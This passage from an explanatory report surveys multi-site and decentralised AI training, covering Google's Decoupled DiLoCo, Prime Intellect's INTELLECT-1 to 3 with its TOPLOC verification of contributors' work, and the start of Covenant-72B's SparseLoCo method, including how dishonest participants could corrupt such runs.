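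6. A gradient of 72 trillion 16-bit values comes to about 1.15 million gigabits. At 6 million Gbps between neighbouring sites, sending it would take about 190 milliseconds.

The total is a little under 220 milliseconds. Bandwidth matters far more than distance here. A ring twice as long would add only 24 milliseconds, whereas halving the bandwidth would add 190 and break the limit. The required bandwidth is enormous, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but the network would still cost little in comparison with everything else:

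| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the fibre | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Buying the servers | $150 billion |

The network would cost $410 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. That estimate may be too low, since Patel's figure for Microsoft's fibre deals is more than 20 times as high, although those deals could cover much more than training traffic. Even a $10 billion network would add only about 4 per cent to the combined cost of the data centres and servers.

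The timing is cautious in some respects. Epoch AI assumes that the processors sit idle during each exchange, whereas Meta and Nvidia have both overlapped communication with computation. It also devotes the entire run to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A real developer would probably spend much of its computing on generating data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and both are easier to divide among sites. The least certain assumption is probably the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches were about a seventeenth as big. If batches of 1.1 billion tokens proved too large, the company would need more updates in the same 100 days and have less time for each exchange.

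### Whether larger sites come first

Epoch AI believes that the design is feasible but that companies would rather avoid it. Every long link adds a possible point of failure, and a company with 23 sites needs permits and skilled workers in 23 places. A single campus could also run any future training methods that turn out to need faster communication than such a network can provide. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over distant ones. It pointed to plans for a Wyoming data centre that would open with 1.8 gigawatts and could grow to 10.

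At least one company connected distant sites before anyone was operating a site of 1 gigawatt or more. In September 2026, Epoch AI's ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and Microsoft had by then had its Fairwater link for about ten months. Epoch AI's forecast could still prove right about training, since Microsoft has not named a model trained over the link. Microsoft also plans to expand the Wisconsin site to several gigawatts, which suggests that it regards larger campuses and long-distance links as complementary.

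### Who owns the machines and who controls the run

The runs and networks differ in who supplies the computers, but in each case one organisation directs the training.

| Run or network | Supplier of the machines | Director of the training | Distance disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | Google | Google | None |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Meta | None, but delays suggest under 20 km |
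| GPT-4.5 | Microsoft | OpenAI | None |
| Nemotron-4 test | Oracle | Nvidia | About 1,000 km |
| Fairwater | Microsoft | Microsoft or a customer | About 1,100 km |

The developer or its cloud provider decides which machines take part in these training runs, and nobody can volunteer a computer, so the runs are fully permissioned. The developer has no reason to suspect that a machine has been set up to report false results, although it still has to look for faulty machines. It can also stop a run easily. Google could have ended the training of Gemini Ultra by shutting down the one program that directed it, however many data centres were involved.

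Renting computers divides responsibility between two companies. OpenAI chose the data and the training method for GPT-4.5, while Microsoft provided the supercomputers. Similarly, Nvidia ran its long-distance test in two data centres in Oracle's cloud. The customer controls the software and can stop the run at any time. The cloud company controls the hardware and could also stop the run by cutting off the customer's access, though a contract would normally limit its right to do so.

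The customer has to trust the cloud company with a very valuable model, and the cloud company has to let the customer run programs on its machines. Each knows who the other is and could sue if the other broke the agreement. Cloud companies also record how much computing their customers use and how much data they send, as Transformer notes, so they can tell who is renting on a large scale. If a developer spread a run over several cloud companies, each company might see only part of the work but would still have a contract with a customer it could name.

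## Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Google trained its Gemini models by keeping every replica synchronised, which required fast links and quick repairs. In April 2026 it published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method with looser synchronisation, in which groups of machines can be far apart, run at different speeds, and drop out and return without stopping the training. People usually associate these features with volunteer networks, but Google controlled all the machines in its experiments, and the method is safe only if each group reports its progress truthfully.

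### Why Google stopped waiting for every machine

In ordinary data parallelism, one broken chip can hold up all the others. Google shortened these interruptions for Gemini 2.5 with elastic training, which continues without the failed "slice", a set of chips wired directly together. Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* describes a demonstration in which engineers deliberately killed one worker. Training resumed in just under two minutes, most of which was spent waiting for a replacement. A pause of that length hardly matters once a day, but a cluster where a chip failed every few seconds would make almost no progress.

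The original DiLoCo doesn't solve this problem, because each synchronisation still waits for the slowest replica. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* presents the new method as a trade-off familiar from distributed computing, between keeping the same parameters on every machine and continuing to run when machines fail or connections break. Google let the parameters differ somewhat between machines so that training could better withstand these failures.

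### Learners and the synchroniser

Google divides its chips into groups called learners, each of which trains one replica. Learners normally communicate only with a central synchroniser, a program that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the official copy of the parameters.

In the main experiments, Google split the model into 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. The procedure for a fragment is as follows:

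1. After every inner step, each learner tells the synchroniser how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received the fragment.
2. The synchroniser waits until at least K learners have reported. This number is the minimum quorum, and Google usually set it to 1.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer for other learners. This extra wait is the grace window.
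4. The synchroniser collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, and works out each one's pseudo-gradient. Missing learners get a weight of zero.
5. It combines the pseudo-gradients according to the learners' weights and applies the outer optimiser.
6. It sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own version and carries on.

The learners keep training throughout. Google allows two inner steps for the whole exchange, which determines how much time the grace window can use:

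spare time = 2 × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum) − (time to synchronise)

There are 0.8 seconds to spare if a step takes 1 second, reaching the quorum takes 0.5 seconds and synchronising takes 0.7 seconds. The synchroniser uses only part of the spare time, to leave a safety margin.

The weight of each learner depends on the two numbers it reported:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

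The first factor rewards learners for doing more work. The second rewards them for using larger batches, because Google considers a contribution better if the learner processed the same amount of text in fewer steps.

Google also changed how the synchroniser combines the pseudo-gradients. It found that pseudo-gradients from different learners point in almost perpendicular directions, so the average of 16 of them is only about a quarter as long as each one. For most of the model, the synchroniser therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the results. It uses plain averaging only for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

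### An example with three learners

Suppose learners A, B and C each process 1 million tokens per step, and K is 2. A and B have each taken 24 steps since they last received a certain fragment, but C has stalled. A and B report, which meets the quorum, so training continues when the grace window closes without C. With tokens counted in millions, A and B each have a weight of 24 × (24 / 24) = 24, so each gets half the total weight. If one parameter has fallen by 0.10 in A and by 0.06 in B, plain averaging gives a combined fall of 0.08.

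C then restarts, receives the update it missed, and takes 12 steps before the fragment is due again. Its weight is 12 × (12 / 12) = 12, while A and B again have 24 each, so the shares are now 40, 40 and 20 per cent. If the parameter has fallen by 0.10 on A, 0.06 on B and 0.04 on C, the combined change is 0.072.

C would have had less influence if it had lost half its chips but kept taking steps at the normal speed. It would have processed the same 12 million tokens over 24 steps, so its weight would have been 12 × (12 / 24) = 6 and its share 11 per cent.

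A learner that has been away too long to catch up this way instead copies a healthy learner's parameters and optimiser records. It stores any updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them before rejoining.

### The failure simulations

Google tested the method by generating failures for hypothetical clusters and imposing them on much smaller real training runs. It assumed that each chip would fail once a year on average, so a cluster of 150,000 chips would have a failure about every 3.5 minutes, and one of 2.4 million chips about every 13 seconds. Each failure removed the chip's whole slice for a random period, and the affected group needed tens of seconds to reorganise.

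The middle columns show the percentage of the cluster's time spent on useful training. The last column shows how often at least part of the cluster was training.

| Arrangement | Useful time, 150,000 chips | Useful time, 1.2 million | Useful time, 2.4 million | Time running, 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| One elastic group | 88% | 58% | 40% | 42% |
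| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% | 99% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% | 99% |

A failure in the single elastic group interrupts the whole cluster, but with 16 learners it interrupts only a sixteenth of it. Google's rule of thumb is that a system with M learners wastes about as much time as a single group with 1/M as many chips. The table supports this, since 16 learners with 2.4 million chips did almost as well as one elastic group with 150,000.

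The chip counts in the table are all simulated. Google used on the order of a thousand real chips and reduced the batch size whenever simulated chips failed. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (Shah and Sun, 2026) mistakenly describes the experiments as healthy training on a cluster of 2.4 million chips.

Google also presents the new method somewhat generously. It promises "strictly zero global downtime" in the paper's abstract, but at 2.4 million chips even 16 learners were running only 99 per cent of the time. In the company's announcement, Douillard compares 88 per cent useful time with 27 per cent for data parallelism without elastic training. Google's existing elastic method would have reached 58 per cent. The advantage also depends on the assumed failure rate, which Google calls aggressive in the paper. If chips failed half as often, a cluster of 2.4 million would have about as many failures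 as the simulated cluster of 1.2 million, and the elastic method's useful time would rise from 40 to roughly 58 per cent.

### Model quality and mixed chips

Skipping the slow learners did little harm to the models. Google trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens while simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism. Decoupled DiLoCo compared less well in shorter runs. After 72 billion tokens and no simulated failures, a model of the same size scored 47.2 on vision with eight learners and 49.3 with data parallelism.

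More learners can also reduce quality. When a model with 2 billion parameters was trained without simulated failures, going from eight learners to 16 lowered its vision score from 37.6 to 33.6, although its text score barely changed. A developer might therefore have to accept a slightly worse model to get the best protection against failures. Google suggests that larger models and more data would reduce this loss of quality.

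The grace window mattered when Google combined two generations of its TPU chips in one run. Four learners ran on v5p chips and four on another type, given as v5e in the paper's text but as v6e in its results table and Douillard's announcement. The slowest learners were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and Google added further random differences in speed.

| Setting | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
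|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for 1, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for 1, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchroniser usually had results from only one learner, and the model was much worse. Waiting briefly for results from more learners restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

Google also simulated adding learners temporarily, as it might at night when other work needs fewer chips. It started with four learners and added up to 12 more for part of the run. With the same total amount of computing, training took 62 per cent as long as with four learners throughout. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80 per cent as long as its own baseline, partly because the whole run had to pause while new replicas received the model.

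The method still needs updates to arrive reasonably promptly. Shah and Sun, of the company FLock.io, tested the DiLoCo family's usual outer optimiser with artificial delays. In a model with 1 billion parameters, a delay of eight synchronisation rounds raised the loss to 241, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. Those eight rounds amounted to 64 inner steps, whereas Google allowed two steps for each exchange. Their models had also hardly begun to learn, with a loss of about 7.5 even without delay. The experiment is a reason for caution about networks where updates may arrive very late, but it doesn't contradict Google's results.

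### A run across four American regions

Google's most realistic test of distance used a model with 12 billion parameters and eight real learners. One was in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard reports that the connections between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which he describes as achievable over existing internet links between data centres. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange fitted within a single computing step.

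Douillard also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, but the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because Google had not tried to reserve the extra bandwidth that it would reserve for a large data-parallel run. The test is good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo can use ordinary links between data centres, but weaker evidence of how much time it would save a company that had already paid for fast ones. For this test, the paper reports only speed, and its benchmark scores come from models with up to 9 billion parameters.

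The announcement's bandwidth figures of 198 Gbps for data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a separate simulation. They match the paper's figures for a model with 5 billion parameters in eight data centres, with one-second steps, 4-bit values and processors busy 95 per cent of the time. With five-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement falls to 0.17 Gbps, about three times the speed of a 60 Mbps home upload connection. Simply using fewer bits per value is unlikely to close that gap. Reducing the values from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09 per cent, but reducing them to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

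### Could several owners share a run?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that Decoupled DiLoCo could let nations or organisations contribute computing power from their own data centres without sending sensitive data to a central facility. The training data could stay where it was, but the parameters would still pass through the synchroniser, and whoever operated it would control the official copy of the model. Every participant would also have a full copy, which the others could not stop it from keeping.

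Google didn't test an arrangement like this. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes decentralised training as work among "geographically and administratively separated" collaborators. Google's learners were geographically separated, but Google administered all of them, operated the synchroniser and decided when to add or remove a learner. The run across four regions was therefore like Gemini Ultra's in ownership, although its connections were far slower than those of a normal company run.

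Decoupled DiLoCo clearly has two of the five properties that Long lists for large-scale decentralised training, because participants can come and go and their computers can differ in power. It lacks at least two others, since every learner must be big enough to hold the whole model and a malicious learner could ruin the run.

### Accidents and dishonesty

Google's simulations describe failures with five quantities: how often chips fail, how many chips there are, how much their speeds vary, how long a group takes to reorganise, and how long a failed chip stays unavailable. The simulated learners can be absent, slow or short of chips, but they never send wrong results. Even an honest learner could do so if faulty hardware silently corrupted its calculations. Neither the quorum nor the grace window would catch the error, because both depend on which learners have reported, not on whether their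 results are right.

Computer scientists call a machine "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way at all. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) assumes that such a machine knows everything about the system and acts as harmfully as possible. Accidental faults are rarely that harmful, but a dishonest participant can choose the most damaging message and send it at the worst moment.

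The Decoupled DiLoCo paper doesn't consider dishonest learners. Its review of earlier research includes Covenant-72B, a model that participants trained over the internet without having to trust one another, but only as another variation on DiLoCo. Ignoring dishonest learners is reasonable for a system that runs on Google's own machines, but would be a serious omission if strangers could join.

The weights are an obvious weakness, because the synchroniser calculates them from numbers that the learners supply. Suppose that eight learners do the same amount of work, and one claims to have processed ten times as many tokens as it really did. The token count appears twice in the formula, so the false claim multiplies that learner's weight by 100 and gives it 93 per cent of the total. A learner could also claim to have taken one step when it had taken 24, which would give it 77 per cent. If K is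 1 and only one learner reports before the grace window closes, that learner's fragment determines the whole update, even if it reports its work truthfully.

Verifying the counts wouldn't be enough, since a learner can report them correctly and still send a false fragment. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine participant can force a plain or weighted average to any value. Suppose two honest learners have pseudo-gradients of 0.10 and 0.06 for some parameter. A dishonest third can make the average −0.50 by sending −1.66, since (0.10 + 0.06 − 1.66) / 3 = −0.50. To hit an exact value, the attacker has to know or guess what the others will send.

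This proof applies directly to the embedding layer, where Decoupled DiLoCo uses plain averaging. In the rest of the model, it averages directions and lengths separately. This gives some protection, because a very long pseudo-gradient has no more influence on the direction than a short one, but it still affects the length. If seven learners send pseudo-gradients of length 1 and an eighth sends one of length 1,000, the average length is about 126, so the update is about 126 times as large as it should be.

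Blanchard and colleagues proposed a safer rule called Krum, which uses the contribution that is closest overall to its nearest neighbours. Krum is designed to tolerate up to two dishonest participants in a group of eight. Its guarantee requires honest contributions to agree quite closely, but Google found that its learners' pseudo-gradients were almost perpendicular. The guarantee probably wouldn't hold for them, so a project with untrusted participants could not assume that adding Krum would make Google's system safe.

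Google's system has a feature that might help to expose false work. The synchroniser can record which learners took part in each update, when their messages arrived, and when they failed, so that Google can later repeat the run and get exactly the same parameters. Google uses these records for debugging and failure simulations. In principle, an inspector with a learner's training data could repeat some of its steps on a trusted machine and compare the results. Each check would take about as much computing as the original work, and the synchroniser would already have added any false contribution to the model before the inspector found it.

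## Prime Intellect's three runs

Google could ignore dishonest learners because it ran every machine itself. Prime Intellect, a startup, has had to decide how far to trust other people's machines, and it decided differently for each of its three INTELLECT models. It trained INTELLECT-1 with contributors it had admitted. For INTELLECT-2, it let anyone generate training examples but updated the model only on machines it trusted. It trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

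### INTELLECT-1

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. Training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the model's test scores were similar to those of some older models trained in one place. Thirty contributors supplied computers, though never all at once. The run began with four servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and peaked at 14 servers, or 112 chips. The servers were in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia.

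The eight chips in each node shared one replica over fast local links. Between nodes, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and sent 8-bit values, as in the earlier example of a model this size. To shorten the values to 8 bits, the software calculated the mean and standard deviation of each block of numbers, then divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal steps.

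A node worked alone for about 38 minutes between synchronisations. The time needed for the exchange depended on where the nodes were:

| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The global median was just under 8 minutes (Epoch AI gives 7), and the average was about 10 because some exchanges took much longer. The nodes passed their values around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. A background program therefore kept measuring the speed between nodes and searched for the order whose slowest link was fastest. With four nodes and a slow link between A and C, for example, the order A–B–C–D would avoid that link, while A–C–B–D would use it.

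Jaghouar and colleagues put the bandwidth between nodes at 0.5 to 4 Gbps. A median exchange time of 469 seconds among 14 nodes corresponds to only about 0.3 Gbps by the formula given earlier. The private network connecting the nodes probably accounts for some of the difference, since Jaghouar and colleagues found that it slowed traffic between continents.

### How nodes joined and left

A new node had to copy the current parameters and optimiser records from one that was already training, which took 30 to 60 minutes. At first, Prime Intellect let the other nodes keep training during the copy. The new node then skipped the rest of the round and sent a pseudo-gradient of zero at the next synchronisation. This worked, but the new node's loss rose briefly when it started training, so Prime Intellect decided to pause the whole run for each arrival. Even 30 arrivals at an hour each would have paused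 the run for only 3 per cent of the 42 days.

Each node sent a signal to a central membership record every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the others tried again without it. The run could continue when it lost nodes one at a time, but when four out of 12 disappeared together, Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy of the model.

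The nodes exchanged pseudo-gradients directly, so INTELLECT-1 had no equivalent of Google's synchroniser. Prime Intellect still directed the run. For example, it decided when to go back to a saved copy of the model, and it changed the mix of training text about 80 per cent of the way through. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, the run was more centralised operationally than algorithmically.

### Approval in place of checking

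All these safeguards were designed for nodes that fail, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe no test for deliberately falsified data. Converting values to 8 bits wouldn't expose a false pseudo-gradient, because the software sets the range from the sender's own numbers. If a node multiplied its pseudo-gradient by 1,000, the range would become 1,000 times as wide. A node that sent false data could also corrupt other contributors' work, since nodes in a ring pass on running totals.

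Prime Intellect relied instead on controlling who took part. The technical report doesn't explain how the company chose contributors, but every node had to join the same private network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Prime Intellect was still building a system that would let anyone securely contribute computing power.

Contributors could be approved without identifying themselves publicly. Jaghouar and colleagues thank companies such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, and people listed only as "klee" or "washout_segment_0b". Prime Intellect may have known who these people were.

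Nous Research also appears to have limited its Consilience 40B run to approved participants, although it describes its Psyche network as open to anyone. The organiser of a run can be stricter than the network requires, so a network's openness doesn't establish who could join a particular run. Consilience 40B has four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and Epoch AI counted both among the largest decentralised pre-training runs up to the end of 2025, with between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP each.

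### INTELLECT-2 and the division of labour

For INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used 285,000 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. In outline, each round of training worked like this:

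1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, making 4,096 attempts in total.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. The training software compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. In the simplest version, advantage = reward − average reward for the problem.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

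If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and requested more attempts until it had enough groups with both right and wrong answers.

The company split this work between trusted and untrusted machines. Outsiders' machines generated the attempts, while a trusted cluster updated the parameters and trusted validators checked what the outsiders sent. More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model, so outsiders did roughly four-fifths of the computing.

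Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the post that launched the run, invited anyone to contribute without needing anyone's approval. A contributor installed a program that tested their computer and registered it in a directory and on a shared ledger. A central program called the orchestrator then sent the computer an invitation. The orchestrator also gave every machine its work and tracked whether it was still running. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that this made the orchestrator a possible single point of failure and said they planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system.

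### Why slow links were enough

In ordinary synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that write attempts must wait for the updated model before starting the next round. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them continue with an older version. Their attempts are then slightly out of date, but a correct solution from an older version is still a useful example. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned just as well from attempts up to four versions old.

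INTELLECT-2 used attempts from two versions back because sending out each new model and collecting attempts took so long. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to all the contributors through a set of relay servers took an average of 14 minutes. In the longer of the two main experiments, collecting enough checked attempts took another 29 minutes, making 43 minutes in all. The trusted cluster needed about 21 minutes for each round of updates, so it could complete two in that time.

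Contributors never had to exchange anything with one another, and a slow machine could send fewer attempts. Each contributor downloaded a lot of data but uploaded very little, mostly text. If 800 DiLoCo replicas had trained the same model, each would have had to send at least 256 gigabits at every synchronisation, even with 8-bit values.

The download could still exclude many households. The average speed was about 590 Mbps. A 100 Mbps line would have needed 83 minutes for each new version, and the cluster would have completed almost four rounds in that time. Jaghouar and colleagues say consumer GPUs can do this kind of work, but a 62-gigabyte model is too large for a single consumer card and would have to be split across several.

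### How the validators checked attempts

Contributors could have saved money by using a smaller model or making up the text. To detect this, Prime Intellect used its own method, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The method relies on the model's hidden state, a list of several thousand internal values that the model uses to work out its next token. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, produces different values.

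1. As it writes, the contributor's machine records the final hidden state once every 32 tokens.
2. It selects the 128 largest values from each record, because rounding affects large values least.
3. It packs their positions and sizes into a proof of 258 bytes.
4. It uploads the attempts with their proofs, and the validators choose some of the files at random.
5. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and recalculates the hidden states.
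6. It compares the results with the proof. If they match closely enough and the file passes the other checks, the attempts can go to the trusted cluster. If not, the system rejects the file, penalises the contributor and removes the machine from the run.

Step 3 works because a set of points can determine a polynomial. For example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) determine the line y = 2x + 1, so they can be stored as its two coefficients instead of as four numbers. Similarly, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The proof for a 10,000-token attempt is about 80 kilobytes.

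Checking text is up to 100 times faster than writing it, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, because a model has to write one token at a time but can process finished text all at once. Checks usually finished within a minute.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because GPUs of different types round their calculations differently. Each stored value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues found a wide gap between honest and altered work:

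| What the contributor did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Used the right model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Used a different model | At least 125 |

The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle changes, such as slight extra training or a small reduction in numerical precision. They measured errors only up to about 2,000 tokens, while INTELLECT-2's attempts could be several times as long. Errors grew moderately with length, so honest work might come closer to the limit in very long attempts.

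A contributor could also let a small model write the text and use the large model only to calculate the proof. The proof would then be correct, so INTELLECT-2 needed a further check on the text itself. There were checks against other ways of cheating too:

| Possible cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Writing with a cheaper model | Look for too many tokens that the large model considers improbable |
| Stopping early to save computing | Accept an early ending only if the large model gave it a probability above 0.1 |
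| Choosing easy problems | Calculate which problems to use from the machine's address, the training step and its number of submissions |
| Reporting impossible scores | Reject values outside fixed limits |

Random checks can deter cheating even if they cover only some of the files. If the validators inspected one file in ten, a contributor who submitted 30 false files would have about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of escaping detection.

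The scores may have been a weakness. Contributors' machines tested the programs the model wrote and reported the results, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe no step in which a validator marked the answers again. A dishonest contributor could have submitted genuine attempts but swapped their scores, giving 1 for 0 and 0 for 1, and still stayed within the limits. The trusted cluster would then have trained the model to favour wrong answers. Marking a sample of the answers again would be a simple way to catch this.

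Attempts are still much easier to check than pseudo-gradients, which an inspector might have to check by repeating the training. A validator can test an attempt quickly, before it affects the model, and a false attempt that gets through is only one of thousands in the round.

### Whether INTELLECT-2 improved on its base

Jaghouar and colleagues claim that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, but their own results show only small differences:

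| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The AIME 2024 set has only 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points is less than one question. These scores give little reason to think that INTELLECT-2 was better than its base overall. It also did not learn to think for a set number of tokens. Its reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, but the experiments ended before it could follow the target closely.

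It isn't clear whether decentralisation was to blame. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement and, they suspect, made training less stable. All the runs together lasted only two weeks, so the two main experiments were short. Out-of-date attempts did no harm in the test with a small model, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't report a comparable run of the 32-billion-parameter model in one cluster. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that outsiders can do most of the computing for this kind of training, but weak evidence about how much the model gains.

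### INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). The training took two months on a cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips, in 64 nodes joined by 400 Gbps links.

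The run kept much of INTELLECT-2's structure. Of the 60 nodes used for reinforcement learning, 44 wrote attempts and 16 updated the model, and the two groups worked asynchronously. But all 60 were in the same cluster, and no outsider supplied computing.

Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why they returned to one cluster. Bandwidth alone probably didn't force the decision. At INTELLECT-2's average speed, sending out a 16-bit copy of the larger model would take about 48 minutes. A training step took about 25 minutes, and the run accepted attempts that used up to eight successive versions of the model, so a delay of two steps might have been tolerable.

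Other features of the run would have been harder to spread among strangers. The machines switched to each new version of the model in the middle of an attempt, because waiting until the end would have more than doubled the length of each step, so a validator would have to know which version wrote each part of the text. The problems were also more complicated. Some required the model to repair real software, for which Prime Intellect stored more than 20,000 prepared environments. For INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines had run only simple programs, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that harder programming tasks would need stronger isolation.

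There may also have been a commercial reason. Prime Intellect says in its release announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, that it used the same software and infrastructure it offers on its platform. Intel Capital, an investor in the company, says it has more than 6,000 customers who want to train models for their own products. A successful run in a well-equipped cluster is probably a better advertisement to those customers than one on strangers' computers.

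INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 84.6 and 61.5 for Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air. These gains are larger than INTELLECT-2's over QwQ-32B, but they aren't a fair test of centralised against decentralised training. INTELLECT-3 started from a base model that had not had this kind of further training, and it learned from a large set of worked examples before reinforcement learning.

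Epoch AI expects the success of INTELLECT-3 to lead to larger decentralised runs. INTELLECT-3 showed that Prime Intellect's asynchronous software works with a much larger model, but it didn't test the software with untrusted participants. As of 1 January 2026, the list of posts on Prime Intellect's website included no newer INTELLECT model.

### How the three runs differ

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
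|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the machines | 30 contributors | Outsiders for writing attempts, Prime Intellect for the rest | Prime Intellect |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Anyone with suitable hardware, to write attempts | Nobody else |
| Protection against dishonesty | Choice of contributors | Checks on attempts | None needed |
| Who coordinated the run | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
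| Connections | Internet, 0.5 to 4 Gbps | Internet, about 0.6 Gbps on average | Local network, 400 Gbps |

INTELLECT-1 was decentralised but permissioned, and Prime Intellect's approval took the place of technical checks. INTELLECT-3 was ordinary centralised training and needed neither.

INTELLECT-2 decentralised the generation of attempts but kept the updating of parameters centralised. Anyone could generate attempts without approval, subject to checks on their work, while a closed, trusted cluster updated the parameters. Generating attempts used most of the run's computing power, but it gave outsiders almost no control over the model, because they could influence the parameters only through attempts that the cluster accepted. Prime Intellect did not accept pseudo-gradients from strangers in any of the three runs. TOPLOC could not have checked them, because it verifies the text a model writes,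 not the changes a machine makes to the model's parameters.

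## Covenant-72B

Unlike Prime Intellect, Covenant AI let strangers send changes to a model's parameters. The company, which began as Templar, started training Covenant-72B in September 2025 and announced the finished model in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could submit pseudo-gradients without approval, and contributors earned cryptocurrency for useful ones.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The run was the largest permissionless pre-training run reported by March 2026, and there is no good evidence of a larger one since. The July 2026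 revision of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the training method, still calls it the largest run of its kind, but Sarfi works for Covenant AI, so this isn't an independent judgement.

### How SparseLoCo shortens the messages

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that sends only a small part of each pseudo-gradient. Each replica trains alone for 30 inner steps and calculates its pseudo-gradient, Δₘ, in the usual way. The rest of the round has four steps:

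1. For error feedback, the replica multiplies its buffer of unsent changes, eₘ, by β, set at 0.95 so that old changes slowly fade, and adds the new pseudo-gradient: aₘ = β × eₘ + Δₘ.
2. It divides the result into chunks of 4,096 values, picks the 64 largest in each chunk (ignoring plus and minus signs), and rounds them to 2 bits: sₘ = Q(Top-k(aₘ)).
3. It sends sₘ and saves everything else for later: eₘ (new) = aₘ − sₘ.
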